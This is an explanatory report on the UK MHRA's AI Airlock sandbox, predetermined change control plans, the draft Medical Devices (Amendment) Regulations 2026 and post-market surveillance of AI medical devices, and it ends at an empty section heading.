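# The MHRA's AI Airlock and the UK's strategy for regulating software and AI medical devices

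## The 2024 strategy and the AI Airlock's place in it

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines, medical devices and blood for transfusion in the United Kingdom. It regulates devices mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which wrote European Union directives into British law and still apply in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland follows the EU's newer device rules.

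An instrument, material, piece of software or other article is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. Software with a medical purpose of its own is called software as a medical device (SaMD). SaMD that relies on AI is called AI as a medical device (AIaMD).

The manufacturer's statement of intended use ("intended purpose" in the regulations) sets out what the product is for, which patients it is for and who will use it. This statement largely determines whether the regulations apply and, if they do, which risk class the device falls into. The classes run from I, the lowest, through IIa and IIb to III. Manufacturers can generally sell a class I device without any independent assessment. For the higher classes, an approved body, which is an organisation designated by the MHRA, must examine the device first. Once the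 device is in use, the manufacturer must keep monitoring its performance and report safety incidents to the MHRA.

AI fits this system poorly because, as the MHRA explained in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the main regulatory concepts developed around devices that behave predictably and stay the same after sale. An AI product may change with every update, give different answers to the same question, or perform well in one hospital and badly in another because the scanners or patients differ. Its manufacturer can struggle to say where the intended use ends, whether tests before sale resemble real conditions, and which updates need a new assessment.

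### The white paper and the MHRA's reply

The government decided against a general AI law in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles to AI in their own fields. The government expected them to issue guidance on how the principles fit the law they already enforce, to work together where their remits overlap, and to monitor their own performance.

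The Secretary of State wrote to the MHRA about this work on 1 February 2024. The agency replied on 30 April with *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (2024), which became its AI strategy. The strategy covers the agency's own use of AI, for example to check licence applications for missing documents, as well as the AI that drug companies use to produce evidence, and AI products. On AI products, the MHRA argued that the 2002 regulations already matched the five principles well and needed updating more than replacing. The table sorts the strategy's commitments by their legal weight at the time.

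| Principle | Law in force | Guidance and voluntary tools | Plans in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Assessment before sale, quality management, monitoring in use | Guidance on software and apps; principles of good machine learning practice | Higher risk classes for many AI products; cyber security guidance by spring 2025 |
| Transparency and explainability | Rules on usability, labelling and information for users | Guidance on writing a statement of intended use and on human factors | Human-factors guidance specific to AI in spring 2025 |
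| Fairness | The MHRA cited none specific to fairness | International documents on bias; recommendations on diversity in health datasets | None with a date |
| Accountability and governance | Duties on manufacturers, assessment bodies and the MHRA | Principles for change control plans, agreed with the US and Canadian regulators | Stronger duties, reaching further along the supply chain; change control plans in law, optional at first |
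| Contestability and redress | Manufacturers' duty to report incidents | The Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a concern | Stricter reporting duties by summer 2024 |

(A predetermined change control plan, or PCCP, lists in advance the changes that a manufacturer may make to a device without seeking new approval.)

The MHRA's provisions for fairness and contestability look weak. It referred manufacturers to international documents on fairness that they are not obliged to follow, even though it also cited an independent review, led by Dame Margaret Whitehead, that had warned of AI devices working less well for women, ethnic minorities and poorer patients. Under the white paper's contestability principle, people should be able to challenge a harmful AI decision. An incident report may lead the MHRA to act against a device, but it gives the patient no way to have the decision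 itself reconsidered.

The strategy's most consequential plan was reclassification. Many AI products were in class I, which requires no independent check before sale, and the MHRA said the reformed regulations would move many of them to a higher class. It did not list the products or set a date. Classification was still unsettled in October 2026, two and a half years after the strategy, when the MHRA announced in *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) that it would begin consulting in 2027 on how to qualify and classify AI devices.

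### How the Airlock works

The strategy also promised a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which a regulator and developers test products against the rules to learn where the rules need to change. The MHRA launched it as the AI Airlock on 9 May 2024 and called it a key part of the new approach (MHRA, 2024).

The MHRA wrote in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the Airlock "is not a route to market", and a company that completes the programme still faces the ordinary assessment. The MHRA similarly warned, when it announced the first participants, that selection is not regulatory approval. Some other sandboxes help companies reach customers sooner. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, lets firms try out products on real consumers.

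Each Airlock project begins with a regulatory problem. Applicants to the pilot proposed their own, most often whether their product was a medical device at all. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), three of the four companies that finished wanted to explore that question. The Airlock team left it out, partly for lack of time and partly because other regulators were already looking at it, and chose newer problems such as invented facts in language models' output. For phase 2, the MHRA grouped its projects under three themes that the pilot had left unresolved.

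To be eligible, an applicant must be a legal entity with the right to market the product in the UK, must intend the product to be a medical device that uses AI, and must commit to the whole programme. The team then looks for a likely benefit to patients, some novelty, a real regulatory difficulty and readiness for testing. In the pilot, two reviewers read each application separately, and a shortlist of nine went on to interviews. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort* page, candidates would pay no fee but would have to fund their own studies, including access to data.

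The work has four stages. The company and the regulator first study the product and the rules that apply to it, then write a test plan with hypotheses and methods. During testing, the team also searches existing law, standards and guidance for gaps. In the pilot, the team read only the five to ten most relevant documents for each problem, and the MHRA acknowledged that it may have missed things as a result. Finally, a review turns the results into recommendations.

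Tests take place in up to three settings:

- A simulation is a workshop in which regulators, clinicians, lawyers, academics, patients and developers work through scenarios together. The product need not even exist yet.
- In a virtual test the software runs on real or synthetic data, away from any clinic.
- In a real-world test it runs in the setting where people would use it, but nobody bases a decision about a patient on its output.

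"Real-world" means less here than it suggests. In phase 2, the MHRA specified that the term covered retrospective or synthetic data and did not mean a clinical investigation, the formal trial that manufacturers use to gather evidence on patients.

A case manager from the MHRA worked with each pilot company. The projects also have a committee of experts from the approved bodies, the NHS, universities and other regulators, including those for data protection and care quality. A board led by clinicians oversees the programme.

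The Airlock produces reports. The pilot produced 40 recommendations and phase 2 another 31, of which 13 address the MHRA and the rest manufacturers, approved bodies and the wider sector. The MHRA draws on the reports when it writes guidance, and it has passed its findings to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body it set up in September 2025. The reports are not formal guidance, as the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page states, so a manufacturer cannot treat a method that worked in the Airlock as one the regulator has endorsed. Changing the regulations also requires new legislation.

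### Three phases

The pilot took applications from 23 September to 7 October 2024. The MHRA counted about 40, while *MHRA* (2026), a profile by the Datasphere Initiative, which tracks sandboxes worldwide, gives 36. About three quarters came from firms with 50 employees or fewer. The agency announced five participants but reported on four. The fifth, Lenus Health, was developing AI to predict risk in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The MHRA recorded its withdrawal, and according to the pilot report, the company that left had gone into administration, a form of insolvency.

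Four participants remained. Philips's tool summarises radiology reports, AutoMedica's answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines, OncoFlow supports decisions about cancer treatment, and Newton's Tree monitors other companies' AI in hospitals. Testing ended in March 2025.

Phase 2 opened on 23 June 2025. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 application* page invited up to four candidates, but 51 applied and the agency accommodated seven by creating two tiers. Only three ran virtual and real-world tests: TORTUS, which drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations; an NHS England tool for discharge summaries; and Panakeia's cancer diagnostic. The other four joined only the workshops. The phase's themes were the scope of intended use, the performance of AI-powered in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples taken from the body), and change control plans together with monitoring after sale.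 The last analysis finished in May 2026.

Applications for phase 3, which covers monitoring and oversight across a device's working life, opened on 6 October 2026. The MHRA intended to select the first wave in November, but in early December it was still inviting applications and had named no participants.

A related sandbox, the AI in Mental Health Airlock, opened on 23 November 2026. It is a joint project between the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines and evaluates treatments for the NHS, and is part of a programme funded by the charity Wellcome. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of those chatbots may be medical devices and others may not, so the question of which products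 count as medical devices, which the pilot set aside, comes up again.

### Errors by a language model, and drift in intended use

AutoMedica's project shows roughly what an Airlock test can establish. Large language models produce text by predicting likely words, so they can make fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. AutoMedica's product, SmartGuideline, is meant to prevent these through retrieval-augmented generation. The software fetches relevant passages from a curated store of NICE guidance and drug information, and the model then answers from those passages.

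UK-licensed doctors each received a clinical question drawn from the same kinds of source and answered it using either SmartGuideline or plain ChatGPT-4o, without knowing which. Human evaluators then checked all 872 answers, 436 from each system. SmartGuideline produced no hallucinations and ChatGPT-4o produced 23 (5.3%). SmartGuideline failed to answer five times and ChatGPT-4o three times, a difference too small to be meaningful.

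An earlier prototype had also avoided hallucinations, but its caution left 35 of 413 questions unanswered. Even the later version could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, yet returned nothing when asked for "referral criteria". The MHRA concluded that guidance should encourage retrieval, and that developers should retest the whole product after adding it in case omissions rise.

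The result is good evidence that retrieval helps with questions the guidelines cover, but weaker evidence that the product is safe. AutoMedica ran the test on its own software, and the Airlock team saw neither the datasets nor the technical files. The questions came from the material that SmartGuideline searches, which gave it an advantage. ChatGPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 5.3% figure may not hold for newer models. Zero errors in 436 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.7%, which would matter in a tool that thousands of doctors use every day. The MHRA accepted that hallucinations may be too rare to appear before sale and wanted better reporting afterwards.

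The TORTUS project in phase 2 tested whether a manufacturer can keep a language model within its stated intended use, a concept fundamental to device law. TORTUS writes up consultations. If it started suggesting diagnoses, it would be outside that use and might fall into a higher risk class. The MHRA reported that, in a trial run alongside real use, possible out-of-scope content appeared in about 39% of notes without active safeguards and 20% with them, although nobody had reprogrammed the product to produce it. One safeguard, built to stop users from manipulating the model, worked in the virtual test but made no significant difference in real use, where users were not trying to manipulate it.

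The remaining fifth of notes is a large share. It also strengthens the case for the reclassification that the MHRA promised in 2024, because members of the Airlock's expert committee pointed out that nobody verifies a class I device's intended-use statement when the device enters the market.

### What the evaluators found, and what the programme costs

The MHRA commissioned an outside evaluation of each phase and published the main findings in its own reports. For the pilot, a University of Nottingham team led by Carl Macrae held 29 interview sessions with 25 people. Companies described the process as open and collaborative, and several said it had pushed them to do safety work they would otherwise have put off. They also felt the short timetable had kept the testing shallow, and some would have taken on more ambitious projects given more time. Stakeholders suggested that future rounds concentrate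 on one technology or a few closely related problems, and the MHRA appears to have followed this advice by giving phase 3 a single theme.

Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated phase 2 and again found high satisfaction, but its criticisms were sharper. Six months was too short, the administration was heavy, and some participants found the workshops too theoretical or felt that people with regulatory expertise dominated them. The most consistent complaint was that the Airlock had yet to produce clear guidance and policy change for the whole sector. This complaint matters most because the Airlock offers no route to market, so its value depends on changing the rules.

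Money and staff limit how fast that can happen. In April 2024 the MHRA had roughly three full-time posts for work on AI devices and expected to have about seven and a half within the year. The MHRA (2025) presented phase 2 as building on commitments in the government's March 2025 reply to the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that had examined the regulation of AI medical devices. Phase 2 received £1 million, and phase 3 has £1.2 million a year until 2029. The MHRA welcomed the phase 3 funding mainly because it frees the programme from annual budgets.

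These are small sums for a programme whose findings are meant to reshape the rules for a whole class of products, and companies cover part of the shortfall themselves. This is a drawback for small firms, which submit most applications. In the pilot, a firm that wanted virtual or real-world testing had to provide its own data and test site, and AutoMedica postponed one planned analysis because it was too expensive. In its phase 2 recommendations, the MHRA said it should secure enough capacity to handle any extra monitoring work that new guidance creates.

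## Approving software changes in advance, and the principles shared with the US and Canada

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a device that an approved body has assessed normally needs a fresh assessment before it can sell the new version. That is reasonable for a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years, but developers of AI models may want to retrain them every few months as hospitals buy new scanners, the mix of patients shifts and more data becomes available. Some products need updates just to stay as accurate as they were when they went on sale.

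Much depends on what counts as a significant change. The NHS's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* lists removing bugs as a minor change, and software starting to make a decision that previously needed a person's input as a significant one. Retraining a model falls in between. The MHRA acknowledged in its phase 2 report that the existing guidance is fragmented and dated, and that many manufacturers instead consult documents written for the newer EU rules. Approved bodies are still working out how to apply the test to AI, so companies often have to ask about each change.

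Panakeia ran into this problem during phase 2, when it compared versions 1.0 and 1.1 of PANProfiler Colorectal, its software that examines tissue images for signs of cancer. Version 1.1 performed better and did not change the intended use, clinical claim, decision logic or risk class, but current guidance did not make clear whether the update was significant. A company in this position may seek a full assessment for every small improvement and so release fewer of them, or it may put a clinically important change into use without outside scrutiny. *AI as a medical device* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, raised the harder case of a model that trains continuously, whose manufacturer can never be sure that the latest adjustment is not significant.

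### What a change plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) moves the assessment forward in time, so that the regulator or approved body examines the listed changes before they happen. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules, divides a plan into three parts in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026):

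- In the description of changes, the manufacturer lists each modification, the reason for it and its limits. It also states whether every customer will get the same update or whether versions will differ between hospitals, and whether updates install automatically or need someone's approval.
- In the change plan, which is a test protocol, the manufacturer specifies the data, methods and pass marks for each modification. It explains how it will stop a change that fails, and how it will release a successful one and inform users.
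- In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each modification alone and of all of them together, including the ways in which one might affect another.

Every change must stay within the device's original intended use. A manufacturer will usually need a new authorisation to revise the plan itself, because loosening a pass mark could affect safety as much as altering the software.

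IMDRF warned that including a plan makes an application slower to prepare and harder to review, which could delay a product's launch. It suggested that a company worried about delay could submit its plan with the first major update instead.

### An invented example: a chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected pneumonia on adults' chest X-rays for a radiologist to confirm. The product and all the figures here are invented. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on new X-rays of adults and release the result if the new version meets three conditions:

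- Sensitivity, the share of patients with pneumonia whom the software flags, is at least 90%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without pneumonia whom it correctly leaves unflagged, is at least 85%.
- Sensitivity has not fallen by more than 3 percentage points in any patient group, compared with the version that the approved body assessed.

The assessed version had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 87%. The company then develops three updates.

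| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Largest fall in any group | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with images from newer scanners | 93% | 88% | 1 point | The company may release it |
| Retraining with images from three more hospitals | 94% | 88% | 5 points, among patients over 80 | The company must not release it |
| Retraining so that the software can also read children's X-rays | 95% | 90% | None | Outside the plan; needs a fresh assessment |

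The second update is better than the first on average, but it misses more pneumonia in the oldest patients. Sensitivity in that group drops from 91% to 86%, so the company has to keep the existing version in use and try again. The third update's scores are the best of all but make no difference, because the approved body assessed a product for adults and never considered whether it was suitable for children.

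If the plan compared each update with the previous version instead of the assessed one, three updates in a row could each lower sensitivity in a group by 2 points and still pass, for a total fall of 6 points. The test set also needs to be large enough. With only 100 pneumonia patients in a group, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the company could not reliably detect a 3-point fall.

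### The joint principles

The MHRA developed its approach to change plans with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health Canada, the Canadian regulator. In October 2021 the three agencies published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Developers should:

1. involve people with different kinds of expertise throughout a product's life;
2. follow good software engineering and security practice;
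3. use data and study participants that represent the intended patients;
4. keep training data separate from test data;
5. base reference standards on the best available methods;
6. fit the model's design to the data and the intended use;
7. assess how well people and the AI perform together;
8. test under clinically relevant conditions;
9. give users clear information;
10. monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining.

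The MHRA and its partners built on these in October 2023 with five principles specifically for change plans. The IMDRF later adopted the same five headings, and its fuller explanations indicate what each means for a manufacturer:

- Focused and bounded: the plan covers specific changes within the original intended use. "Retrain on new X-rays of adults" could qualify, but "improve the model" could not.
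- Risk-based: the manufacturer designs the plan around the risks of each change and manages them through the same process as the device's other risks.
- Evidence-based: the manufacturer gathers evidence throughout the product's life that the device remains safe and effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks.
- Transparent: users learn how the device performs before and after a change, and regulators get enough detail to judge the plan.
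- Total product lifecycle: the manufacturer keeps taking account of users' views, new data and new risks for as long as the device is in use.

In June 2024 the three agencies added principles on transparency, which cover who needs information about a machine-learning device and why, what they should be told, and where, when and how. The MHRA's *Software and artificial intelligence (AI) as a medical device* (2023), a guidance page the agency updates from time to time, now refers manufacturers to both the change-plan and the transparency principles.

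These principles are not legally binding, and each regulator still applies its own rules. They are useful mainly because a company that sells in all three countries can prepare for each in broadly the same way.

The IMDRF, a larger group of regulators, has since continued this work. It published its own ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025 and its document on change plans in August 2026. The document on change plans covers all medical device software, whereas the three agencies had written only about machine learning. It is not binding either, and it leaves each country to decide which changes a plan may include. Countries also differ on which changes need approval, so a plan that works in one may not fit another.

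### The draft 2026 regulations

The United States is well ahead of Britain in giving change plans legal force. In the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to accept them. The FDA had already allowed companies to include them in applications for some time, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

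The MHRA has supported change plans since 2023, but British regulations do not provide for them. Companies in phase 2 of the Airlock called this a significant barrier. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would remove that barrier. The MHRA (2026) published the draft through the World Trade Organization on 8 May 2026, giving other member countries a chance to comment. It also surveyed companies, healthcare providers and patients about the draft's likely effects until 19 June.

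Change plans would be voluntary. *UK draft regulation* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Casus Consulting, describes a procedure in which the manufacturer submits its plan during the initial assessment, before the device goes on sale. If the approved body accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without seeking approval for each one. According to *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*, a summary by the industry group Medilink South West, the manufacturer would have to stay within the plan and support its changes with quality management, risk management and data from the device's use. The draft regulations also contain cybersecurity requirements for software and would require manufacturers to state whether a device contains AI when they register it.

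The FDA itself reviews these plans in the United States, but in Britain several approved bodies would review them, and these bodies already differ on what counts as a significant change. Without detailed guidance, one might accept a plan that another would reject.

The MHRA noted that the provisions apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which excludes class I devices. Manufacturers of class I software would continue to judge changes themselves. The promised reclassification of AI products would make more of them eligible for change plans, but the draft does little to settle how they will be reclassified. Casus Consulting found no equivalent of the EU's special classification rule for software, so manufacturers would have to apply the general rules for powered devices.

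### Devices authorised abroad

The same draft would create a shorter route to the British market for devices that regulators in Australia, Canada or the United States have already authorised. Most qualifying software would follow Route 3, the most demanding version. According to the MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), an approved body would confirm the foreign authorisation and the device's British risk class, then review the company's monitoring plan and up to five years of data from use. The company would not need the full British assessment.

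For software, the company must also compare the patients, users and settings in the two countries and show that any differences will not make the device less safe or effective. This safeguard is important for AI because its accuracy can depend heavily on local conditions.

Accounts differ on how the approved body would handle a change plan that a foreign regulator has already accepted. According to the MHRA's summary, the approved body reviews whether the plan is appropriate. Casus Consulting reads the draft as requiring a plan that meets the British rules, but says the approved body need only confirm that the foreign regulator accepted it. On that reading, acceptance criteria chosen for the American market could apply to updates in Britain without a British body examining them closely.

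The law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Products* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected adoption date and June 2027 as the date the regulations would take effect. In early December they still appeared to be a draft, with no sign that ministers had laid them before Parliament or made them law.

Many devices may never need the new British procedure. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced a plan to accept devices with the EU's CE mark indefinitely, provided they comply with current EU rules. EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) reported that this too needs legislation. Companies using this route would presumably take significant changes to a notified body, the EU's equivalent of an approved body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes an EU proposal to let manufacturers agree change plans with notified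 bodies.

### The Airlock's trial on a language model

NHS England used phase 2 of the Airlock to test a change plan for Safe Summarisation, its discharge-summary tool based on a large language model. The team worked with synthetic data and ready-made models (Templeman-Coleman, 2026, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*). One question was whether a plan could let the developer replace the underlying model with a newer one, for instance Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6.

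The team's plan covered changes to the prompts (the instructions given to the model), the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Each kind of change had its own trigger, evidence requirements and human sign-off. An update had to pass checks for problems such as invented facts and missing information before it could go ahead. The team used the same measures to monitor the tool in use, so poor results there could also hold up a planned change.

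Templeman-Coleman, a delivery manager on the NHS England team, concluded that change plans and monitoring can work well together. The trial shows that a developer can write a workable procedure for a language model, but it provides little evidence that the procedure would catch a harmful update, because the records were synthetic and NHS England was testing its own product. The MHRA also reported that using one language model to grade another's output was not enough on its own, and that clinicians still had to check the scores.

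### The workshop of 11 February 2026

The MHRA took these questions to a workshop on 11 February 2026, which the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, helped run. Participants came from the MHRA, NICE, the NHS, industry, universities and other organisations. They considered Safe Summarisation and two other products. DeepX AI's Dermosight helps assess skin lesions in pharmacies for possible cancer, and Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans and genetic data to help identify inherited eye disease.

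According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which is not a statement of policy, the agency asked participants to test a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. Users first ask whether the intended use has changed, then examine the changes to the product and model, and finally assess the impact. Participants agreed that extending a product from adults to children would probably be significant, and that a plan should never cover a change that raises the risk class. They also thought technical changes alone were a poor guide to significance. For example, removing a clinician's check may make the product riskier without changing the model.

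They disagreed about how closely regulators should be involved. Some wanted oversight of most changes, while others thought even significant ones could sometimes get a lighter review. They also disagreed about new patient groups when the original intended use is as broad as "all patients". A manufacturer could argue that this wording already covers everyone, even if its training data included few people from some groups.

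Participants were more cautious about language models than NHS England had been in its trial. They thought a change plan might cover small changes to prompts, but in most cases would not cover a switch to a different version of the underlying model. If the MHRA takes the same view, developers usually could not use a change plan for one of their most consequential updates.

Eye2Gene's developer would like to add new genes to the software as researchers link them to inherited eye disease. Participants could not settle whether each addition would change the product's intended use or whether a plan could provide for it in advance. They agreed that a gene would need fresh assessment if the approved plan did not mention it or the developer lacked adequate evidence. For rare diseases, however, the developer may be unable to collect enough new clinical data within a reasonable time.

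Developers compare versions of their software on a fixed set of cases, called a benchmark dataset. As Eye2Gene covers more genes, patients and types of scanner, an old benchmark becomes less representative of the cases it handles. Participants thought developers would probably have to update their benchmarks. But a new benchmark changes the standard that the approved body agreed to, and a better score may then reflect easier cases rather than a better model.

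DeepX wanted to use a plan to correct a known weakness in its software, which may perform worse on darker skin because UK datasets contain few images of it. Participants supported, in principle, planned retraining to close such gaps. They were less sure which data to use, because regulators have not yet established whether images from abroad or synthetic images are acceptable, and synthetic data can amplify bias.

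Participants strongly agreed that manufacturers should track the combined effect of small changes, such as the repeated 2-point losses in the X-ray example. They did not settle how much change should trigger a new assessment.

They asked the MHRA for clearer limits on what a plan may cover, expectations for benchmarks, worked examples and templates. They also wanted to know when evidence from real use should override a planned update. In its phase 2 report, the MHRA recommended that it develop guidance on the limits and content of change plans and on when a change to an AI device is significant. The National Commission also made a recommendation on managing change. The MHRA promised draft guidance on this by December 2026, but did not appear to have published it by the start of that month.

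Participants also urged the MHRA to align its guidance with that of other countries so that companies would not have to duplicate their applications. The agency's cooperation with the FDA has included the MHRA-FDA Pioneer Programme since June 2026, but each regulator still makes its own decisions.

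## Monitoring AI devices once they are in use

An AI device can become less accurate without any change to its software, because a hospital's patients, equipment or working practices no longer match those in the original tests. Developers call this performance drift. Detecting it is part of post-market surveillance (PMS), the manufacturer's duty to collect and act on evidence about a device once it is in use.

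The government strengthened this duty in *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*, which added Part 4A to the 2002 regulations and took effect on 16 June 2025. Part 4A contains no rules specific to AI.

### Which devices the rules cover

Part 4A applies to devices that a manufacturer supplies in Great Britain from 16 June 2025, whether they carry the British UKCA mark or the EU's CE mark. For models already on sale, the older rules still cover units supplied before that date, as the MHRA's *Introduction and scope* explains. Part 4A excludes devices under clinical investigation and models that the manufacturer had already discontinued. It also excludes devices that hospitals make in-house, for which the MHRA has separate guidance.

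In Northern Ireland, manufacturers follow the surveillance rules in the EU's device regulations. They still report incidents there to the MHRA, but on EU forms, according to the MHRA's *Manufacturers Online Reporting Environment (MORE)* (2025).

### What manufacturers must do

**The plan and its data.** Each manufacturer needs a surveillance plan in proportion to the device's risk. The plan states how long the device should perform as intended and how the company will collect and assess:

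- reports of incidents and side effects;
- complaints and feedback from users and suppliers, and the experience of patients where appropriate;
- information about corrective actions;
- information about similar devices, including those sold abroad.

This evidence must be good enough to describe the device's performance accurately. The manufacturer must also set its own thresholds in the plan for revisiting the risk analysis, and choose a statistical method for recognising a significant rise in incidents.

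**Serious incidents.** An incident can be a malfunction, a deterioration in performance, or a wrong result from a diagnostic device that informs a treatment decision. It is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. Indirect harm counts, and the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* gives misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as examples. The deadlines run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem:

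- 2 days for a serious public health threat;
- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health;
- 15 days for any other serious incident, down from 30 under the old rules.

The manufacturer must then investigate and send a final report, for which there is no fixed deadline.

A manufacturer must report a significant rise in the frequency or severity of incidents, including those too minor to report individually, if it considers that the rise could significantly worsen the balance of risks and benefits. Manufacturers of in vitro diagnostics must also report a significant rise in expected erroneous results, compared with the performance stated in the instructions. This second duty does not apply to software that reads scans, although it would be well suited to reporting a fall in such software's accuracy.

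**Corrective action.** A manufacturer that finds a risk to safety or performance must act as soon as possible and tell its approved body, which checks whether the device's certificate is still valid. If the action is meant to prevent serious incidents with devices already supplied, the manufacturer must also notify the MHRA and users. Such actions include recalls, software updates and new advice to users. The manufacturer normally sends the MHRA its proposed notice first, but can act immediately in urgent cases.

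The manufacturer must also summarise its findings in periodic reports. The MHRA's *Requirements of the manufacturer's PMS system* sets out the intervals, which depend on the device's risk class. In vitro diagnostics have their own risk classes.

| Risk class | First report due within | Minimum frequency of updates | Approved body's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3 years | Every 3 years | None |
| IIa | 2 years | Every 2 years | Takes the report into account in its routine checks |
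| IIb | 1 year | Every year | Takes the report into account in its routine checks |
| III | 1 year | Every year | Reviews each report and writes up its conclusions |

The MHRA does not routinely receive these reports. It can ask for one, and the manufacturer then has three working days to supply it.

### An invented example: a hospital replaces its scanners

Suppose a class IIa tool marks possible lung cancers on CT scans for a radiologist to check. The product and figures are invented. A hospital replaces its scanners, the new images look slightly different, and the tool's sensitivity falls from 92% to 84%. If the hospital scans 200 patients with lung cancer a year, the tool now misses 32 of them instead of 16.

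| Duty | Would it reveal the fall? | Who holds the data? | How long could discovery take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance plan | Only if the company tracks image quality or accuracy at each hospital | The hospital has the scans and diagnoses; the company may have the tool's outputs | Days or weeks for a change in the images; more than a year for the fall in sensitivity |
| Serious incident report | It might reveal one missed cancer, but not the fall | The hospital, or another one that later diagnoses the patient | Months or years for the cancer to emerge, then up to 15 days to report it |
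| Trend report | Only if the company hears of enough missed cancers | The company, but only for the cases it hears about | Longer than for a single incident |
| Corrective action | No, because it begins after someone has found the problem | The company and the hospital | Not applicable |
| Periodic report | Only if the company has already collected the right data | The company | Up to 2 years |

Measuring sensitivity takes a long time because someone has to find the cancers that the tool missed, which means following patients who appeared to be healthy. A single hospital also has few cases to measure. After three months, with about 50 confirmed cancers, a measured sensitivity of 84% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the true figure could still be 92%. A full year's 200 cases would narrow the margin to about 5 points, enough to show a fall from 92%, but the hospital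 would need still more time to find the missed cancers.

Pooling data from many hospitals does not help if only one has changed its scanners. With 20 hospitals of equal size, average sensitivity would fall from 92% to 91.6%, and the company would probably not notice. It would need to compare hospitals with one another, or know when each one changed its equipment.

### Why missed diagnoses go unreported

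Incidents involving medical software are most likely to result in indirect harm, according to the MHRA guidance summarised in the AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*. This harm is also hard to notice. If software misses a cancer, the patient goes home with an apparently clear scan, whereas a nurse may notice at once when an infusion pump fails.

The cancer may be found a year later at a different hospital. A clinician there would have to look up the old scan, recognise that the cancer was already visible, find out that AI was involved and report the case to the manufacturer or the MHRA. The radiologist missed it too, so the clinician may well blame the error on human judgement.

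If the radiologist catches the cancer, the software's error may still be reportable, because the MHRA's test includes harm that a clinician prevented. But a radiologist who routinely corrects the tool's mistakes has little reason to report each one. The company also expects the tool to miss 8 cancers in every 100, so a single miss isn't evidence that its performance has changed.

The MHRA found in its pilot report that users and manufacturers underused the existing reporting systems, and that problems such as drift often came to light only after harm, if at all. It added in its phase 2 report that the surveillance rules assume changes in performance are discrete and detectable, whereas some AI systems may change continuously and in ways that are hard to observe.

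### The pilot's test of live monitoring

Newton's Tree used the Airlock's pilot to test FAMOS, a dashboard that monitors other companies' AI tools while hospitals use them. It tracks the quality of the images going into the AI, the pattern of results coming out, and how often clinicians agree with those results. Hospitals can look into individual cases, while manufacturers and regulators see only anonymous trends.

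The company set up FAMOS at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde to monitor chest X-ray tools from Qure.ai and Annalise. The study was retrospective, with a planned sample of about 3,000 patients. Four readers at each site also interpreted X-rays with the AI's help so the team could see whether they came to rely on it.

Interim results showed that data reached the dashboard with little delay. X-rays from Glasgow had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds. The Glasgow images also fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. This clustering is encouraging for the scanner example, since images from new scanners might form a new cluster within days.

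Readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often as the study went on, while agreement in Leeds stayed fairly stable. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The MHRA's summary called it "a pattern of over-reliance", but the interim results don't establish that. All four Glasgow readers were trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or in the early morning. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and they worked office hours. A single reader could also have caused the trend.

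A larger limitation is that none of the three measures shows how accurate the AI is. A hospital could see from poorer images or fewer positive results that something had changed, but it would still have to check diagnoses to learn whether the AI was missing disease. The interim results did not include a case in which FAMOS caught a real fall in accuracy. Newton's Tree also had no established method for deciding how large a change should trigger action.

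### Thresholds and human checks in phase 2

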